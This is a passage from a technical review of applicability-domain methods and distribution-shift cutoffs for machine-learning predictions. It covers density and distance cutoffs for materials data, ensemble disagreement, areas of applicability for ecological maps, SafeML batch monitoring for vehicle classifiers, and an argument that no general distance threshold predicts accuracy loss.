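In 16 of the 20 combinations, the cutoff separated the groups perfectly. On the two steel datasets, 11% and 17% of the groups accepted by the linear regression cutoffs were outside the domain. On superconductors, the cutoffs for the support vector models and the random forest rejected more than 30% of the groups inside the domain. The perfect scores are inflated because Schultz and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same groups they used to score it. They acknowledge that this can lead to overfitting.

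The row for steel strength is evidence against a general threshold even within one small dataset. If the density at a new alloy is a fifth of the highest density, d is 0.80. The alloy would then meet the cutoffs for the neural networks and the random forest, but not those for the linear regressions and the support vector models. Its d is the same for all four types of model because d depends only on the features.

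The cutoffs worked less well for single predictions, which counted as acceptable if their absolute error was no larger than the average deviation of the training values from their mean. F1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. In seven of the 20 combinations, recall was 100% and precision was no higher than the share of acceptable predictions in the whole set, so the best cutoff accepted practically everything. For the random forest on superconductors, 38% of the accepted predictions had errors that were too large. Part of the difficulty is chance, since a poor model sometimes gives a nearly correct answer and a good one sometimes doesn't.

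The researchers also looked for conditions in which the procedure fails. When they shuffled the target values, the model had nothing to learn, so every group was outside the domain and no cutoff could help. When they used artificial data without distinct clusters, the held-out data were too similar to the training data for the model to fail on them, so the procedure couldn't locate the boundary. A hospital whose archive contained no unusual X-rays would have the same problem. The method also did somewhat worse with more than 50 features, and it has been tested only on tabular data. For images, the researchers suggest computing the density from a neural network's internal features, but they haven't tried this.

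### Distance compared with disagreement

Khurshid and colleagues wanted to know when to trust a model that predicts the yield of a vaccine factory from sensor readings. They compared eight techniques for defining the domain, some in several variants, on five public datasets. For each technique, they sorted the test examples from most to least typical and accepted them in that order while the average error of those accepted stayed below a limit. The coverage is the share of examples accepted.

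| Technique | California house prices | Energy use of buildings | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of an ensemble's predictions | 47.8% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
| Distance from the centre of the training data | 67.6% | 26.7% | 47.9% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest training example | 36.3% | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Angle to the nearest training examples | 5.2% | 62.3% | 22.9% |

The spread of an ensemble's predictions was best on average. It measures how much the models disagree about an input rather than how far the input is from the training data. The best distance measure varied by dataset. Distance from the centre had the highest coverage of the four on house prices and the lowest on energy use.

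The team also tried a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so running it many times on the same input gives a spread of predictions. Coverage was 67.9% when the team used this spread to judge the network's own predictions, but 44.6% when they used it to judge those of other models. An applicability domain therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the training data.

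The team split each dataset at random into training and test examples, so the results show which techniques can find the less accurate predictions on ordinary data, not which technique is best under distribution shift. The researchers also used their judgement to set the limit on the average error, and they note that a different limit could change the ranking.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can be a poor guide to error outside the range of the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, give an example in which a random forest's predictions become highly unreliable beyond that range while the spread of its trees' predictions stays constant, because the trees can all give the same wrong answer.

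### The area of applicability of a map

Ecologists often train a model on field samples and use it to map a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma cite a global map of soil nematodes that gives predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, where none of the samples were collected. They propose showing predictions only within an area of applicability, where the model's error should, on average, match the error measured by cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the training data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others.

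The method scales every feature, such as rainfall or temperature, and gives more weight to features that matter more to the model. For each place on the map it then computes a dissimilarity index:

DI = distance to the nearest training example / average distance between training examples

To find the cutoff, the method computes the same index for every training example, using the nearest example in a different fold. It discards as outliers any values that exceed the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the lower and upper quartiles, then uses the largest remaining value as the cutoff. For example, if the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.30, it discards values above 0.60. If the largest remaining value is 0.55, the cutoff is 0.55.

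This cutoff sets the area of applicability, where a model should be about as accurate as it was in cross-validation, even if that accuracy was poor. The cutoff also depends on how researchers choose the folds. If they hold out whole regions instead of scattered places, the held-out examples tend to be less like the rest, which raises both the cutoff and the measured error. The same model then gets a larger area, but with a higher expected error. Meyer and Pebesma conclude that it is hard to argue for one area that suits every user. They recommend estimating how error grows with the index, so that users can choose the area that meets their own requirements.

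In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on an artificial map of Europe where they knew the correct value everywhere. They trained random forests on 100 places, chosen either at random or in ten clusters.

| Training places | Error in cross-validation | True error, whole map | True error, area of applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
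| Random | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.044 |
| Clustered | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.078 |

With random places, the true error was twice the cross-validation error over the whole map but slightly below it inside the area of applicability, so the cutoff worked as Meyer and Pebesma intended. With clustered places, the cross-validation error already matched the true error over the whole map, and the true error was lower inside the area of applicability.

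Schumacher and colleagues also point out a weakness of the index. A place that resembles one isolated training example can have the same value as a place that resembles ten. They therefore count the training examples within the cutoff distance, and in their simulation, predictions tended to be more accurate where the count was higher.

### Monitoring batches of inputs

A safety monitor may have to decide within seconds whether a car should keep using its classifier. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing the inputs the classifier receives in use with its training data. During training, the developer stores the cumulative distribution of each feature within each class. In use, the monitor collects a batch of inputs, groups them by predicted class and measures how far their distributions are from the stored ones, for example by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov or Wasserstein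 distance. If the distance is small, the system continues. If it is slightly too large, the monitor collects more inputs, and if it is much too large, the driver takes over.

The team also used the distances to estimate accuracy, but the estimates could be badly wrong. In one test, each class occupied two opposite corners of a square, a pattern that no straight line can separate. A linear classifier's lowest accuracy over ten test folds was 51%, but the estimates from five distances ranged from 76% to 99%. This is probably because each feature taken alone has almost the same distribution in both classes, so mixing up the classes hardly changes it. The test involved no distribution shift, so the classifier was inaccurate from the start. Aslansefat and colleagues also acknowledge that some models are robust to certain shifts, which makes a distance less useful as a warning.

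The original method left the choice of cutoff to the user. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) start from the distance between the training data and the examples the classifier got wrong during development, then raise the cutoff in small steps to find a good balance between missed failures and false alarms. They tested this in a driving simulator with classifiers that labelled drivers as safe, moderate or dangerous. The table gives the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances.

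| Classifier | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.019 | 0.083 |
| Random forest | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.058 | 0.177 |

A cutoff of 0.05 is about halfway between the two averages for the nearest-neighbour classifier but below the LSTM's average for correct predictions, so it would raise many false alarms for the LSTM. A cutoff of 0.07 would separate the averages for all three, though these are only three classifiers on one task. The distances also grew with batch size, so a cutoff is valid only for a particular batch size.

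For the nearest-neighbour classifier, Farhad and colleagues found suitable cutoffs for most distances when the drivers were moderate, but the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse when the drivers were dangerous. The test was also easier than real use because it left out the batches that are hardest to judge, those between failure (all 120 inputs wrong) and success (80% right). In a second test, on photographs of traffic signs, the distance completely separated right from wrong predictions, but most of the wrong ones came from a type of sign that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

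Engineers have since applied SafeML to tasks such as inspecting offshore wind turbines with drones. According to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. But *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes choosing the cutoff as a challenge.

### Testing the general-threshold claim

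Suppose a user accepts an accuracy drop of at most τ percentage points. The claim that a general threshold exists is that there is some distance D and some number t such that, for every model, every source P and every target Q,

accuracy drop ≤ τ if and only if D(P, Q) ≤ t

A general threshold t would have to meet two conditions: accuracy is acceptable at every distance up to t, and unacceptable at every distance above it. Requiring a fixed accuracy instead of a maximum drop would make such a threshold even harder to find, since a model with 79% accuracy on the source data already fails an 80% requirement at a distance of zero.

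The claim about distances up to t can be true if the right answer for each input stays the same. The accuracy drop then can't exceed the total variation distance between the two input distributions, so a user who accepts a drop of five percentage points can set t to 0.05. Corresponding values of t for two other measures follow from standard inequalities.

| Measure | Largest value that guarantees a drop of at most 5 points |
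|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.005 |
| AUC of the best possible discriminator | 0.525 |
| Wasserstein distance | no value above 0 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | no value above 0 |
| Fréchet distance | none, not even 0 |

A small Wasserstein distance or MMD does not guarantee a small drop in accuracy, because a tiny shift can move every input into a region where the model is wrong. Suppose a network errs only on inputs between 0 and 0.001. If all source inputs are at −0.0005 and all target inputs are at 0.0005, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001, but accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. Scaling down the region and the inputs gives the same drop at any smaller distance. The Fréchet distance can be zero even when the distributions differ, since it compares only means and covariances.

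The guaranteed thresholds are too strict to be of much use. If a network takes 784 independent, normally distributed inputs, raising each by 0.0045 standard deviations produces a total variation distance of 0.05. Almost any real target distribution would exceed this threshold, including many on which the network works well. None of these guarantees holds if the correct answer for a given input can change.

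The claim about distances above t is false even when the labels don't change. A model that is right about every possible input loses no accuracy however far the inputs move, so a large distance can't imply a loss for every model. An imperfect model can even improve. Moving inputs away from a network's decision boundary can lower its error, and the pathology network that Guan and Zhou tested did slightly better at a hospital whose images were far from the reference data. The weaker claim that accuracy isn't guaranteed beyond t is true, but a user who treats the lack of a guarantee as evidence that the model is inaccurate will reject many good predictions.

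The certified tests of Klivans and colleagues avoid part of this problem, but only because their cutoff is specific to one class of models.

### What a cutoff can still do

Although the general claim fails, a cutoff can still work when someone calibrates it for one model and one kind of data. On the artificial map of Europe, such a cutoff identified the area in which the cross-validation error was realistic, and the cutoffs for materials usually separated good groups of predictions from bad ones. This approach depends on held-out failures that resemble future ones. A hospital could calibrate a cutoff by training its network without the X-rays from one type of machine and then testing it on them. The cutoff would be useful when the hospital gets another new machine, but of little use for patients with a new variant of a disease.

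Even for one model, a cutoff may reflect the user's tolerance for error more than any change in the model's behaviour. The network with 95% accuracy on daytime images and 60% on night images loses accuracy steadily as the share of night images rises. It falls below 90% accuracy when night images make up 14% of the total, below 80% at 43%, and below 70% at 71%. Schultz and colleagues found the same dependence on tolerance with a random forest on the Friedman data. When they lowered the tolerated error on single predictions from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0.01, in units of the average deviation, the best cutoff moved from 1.00 to 0.74 and then to 0.27. At the strictest tolerance, only 19% of the accepted predictions met it. When accuracy declines smoothly, the whole curve is more informative than a single cutoff and lets users choose their own.

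A cutoff is less arbitrary when accuracy drops abruptly. On the noisy digits of Li and colleagues, the accuracy of ResNet-50 with ordinary training fell from above 80% at level 5 to below 60% at level 6, so users who required 60%, 70% or 80% accuracy would all put the cutoff between those two levels. But a sharp break need not be in the same place for every model. The small convolutional network was already below 80% at level 4. A cutoff strict enough for it would reject images that ResNet-50 classifies almost perfectly, while a cutoff suited to ResNet-50 would accept images that the small network gets wrong about half the time.

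The two networks also illustrate a more basic objection to measuring distance from the training set. They trained on the same digits, so every test image was equally far from the training data for both, yet the larger network tolerated more noise. If better internal features can keep a network accurate farther from its training data, distance should be computed from what the model has learned, not between images. Several methods already do something like this. Meyer and Pebesma weight each feature by its importance to the model and cite a proposal by Janet and colleagues (2019) to measure distance in a neural network's internal features. Farhad and colleagues used features from the last layer for the traffic signs.

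A distance measured in a network's own features may predict errors better, but it makes a general threshold harder to define because each network has different features and so a different scale. It can also miss a harmful change if the features don't capture the relevant information. Better features don't help a network tolerate larger shifts of every kind. For example, CLIP's pretrained features helped with steeply rotated digits but not with noisy ones.
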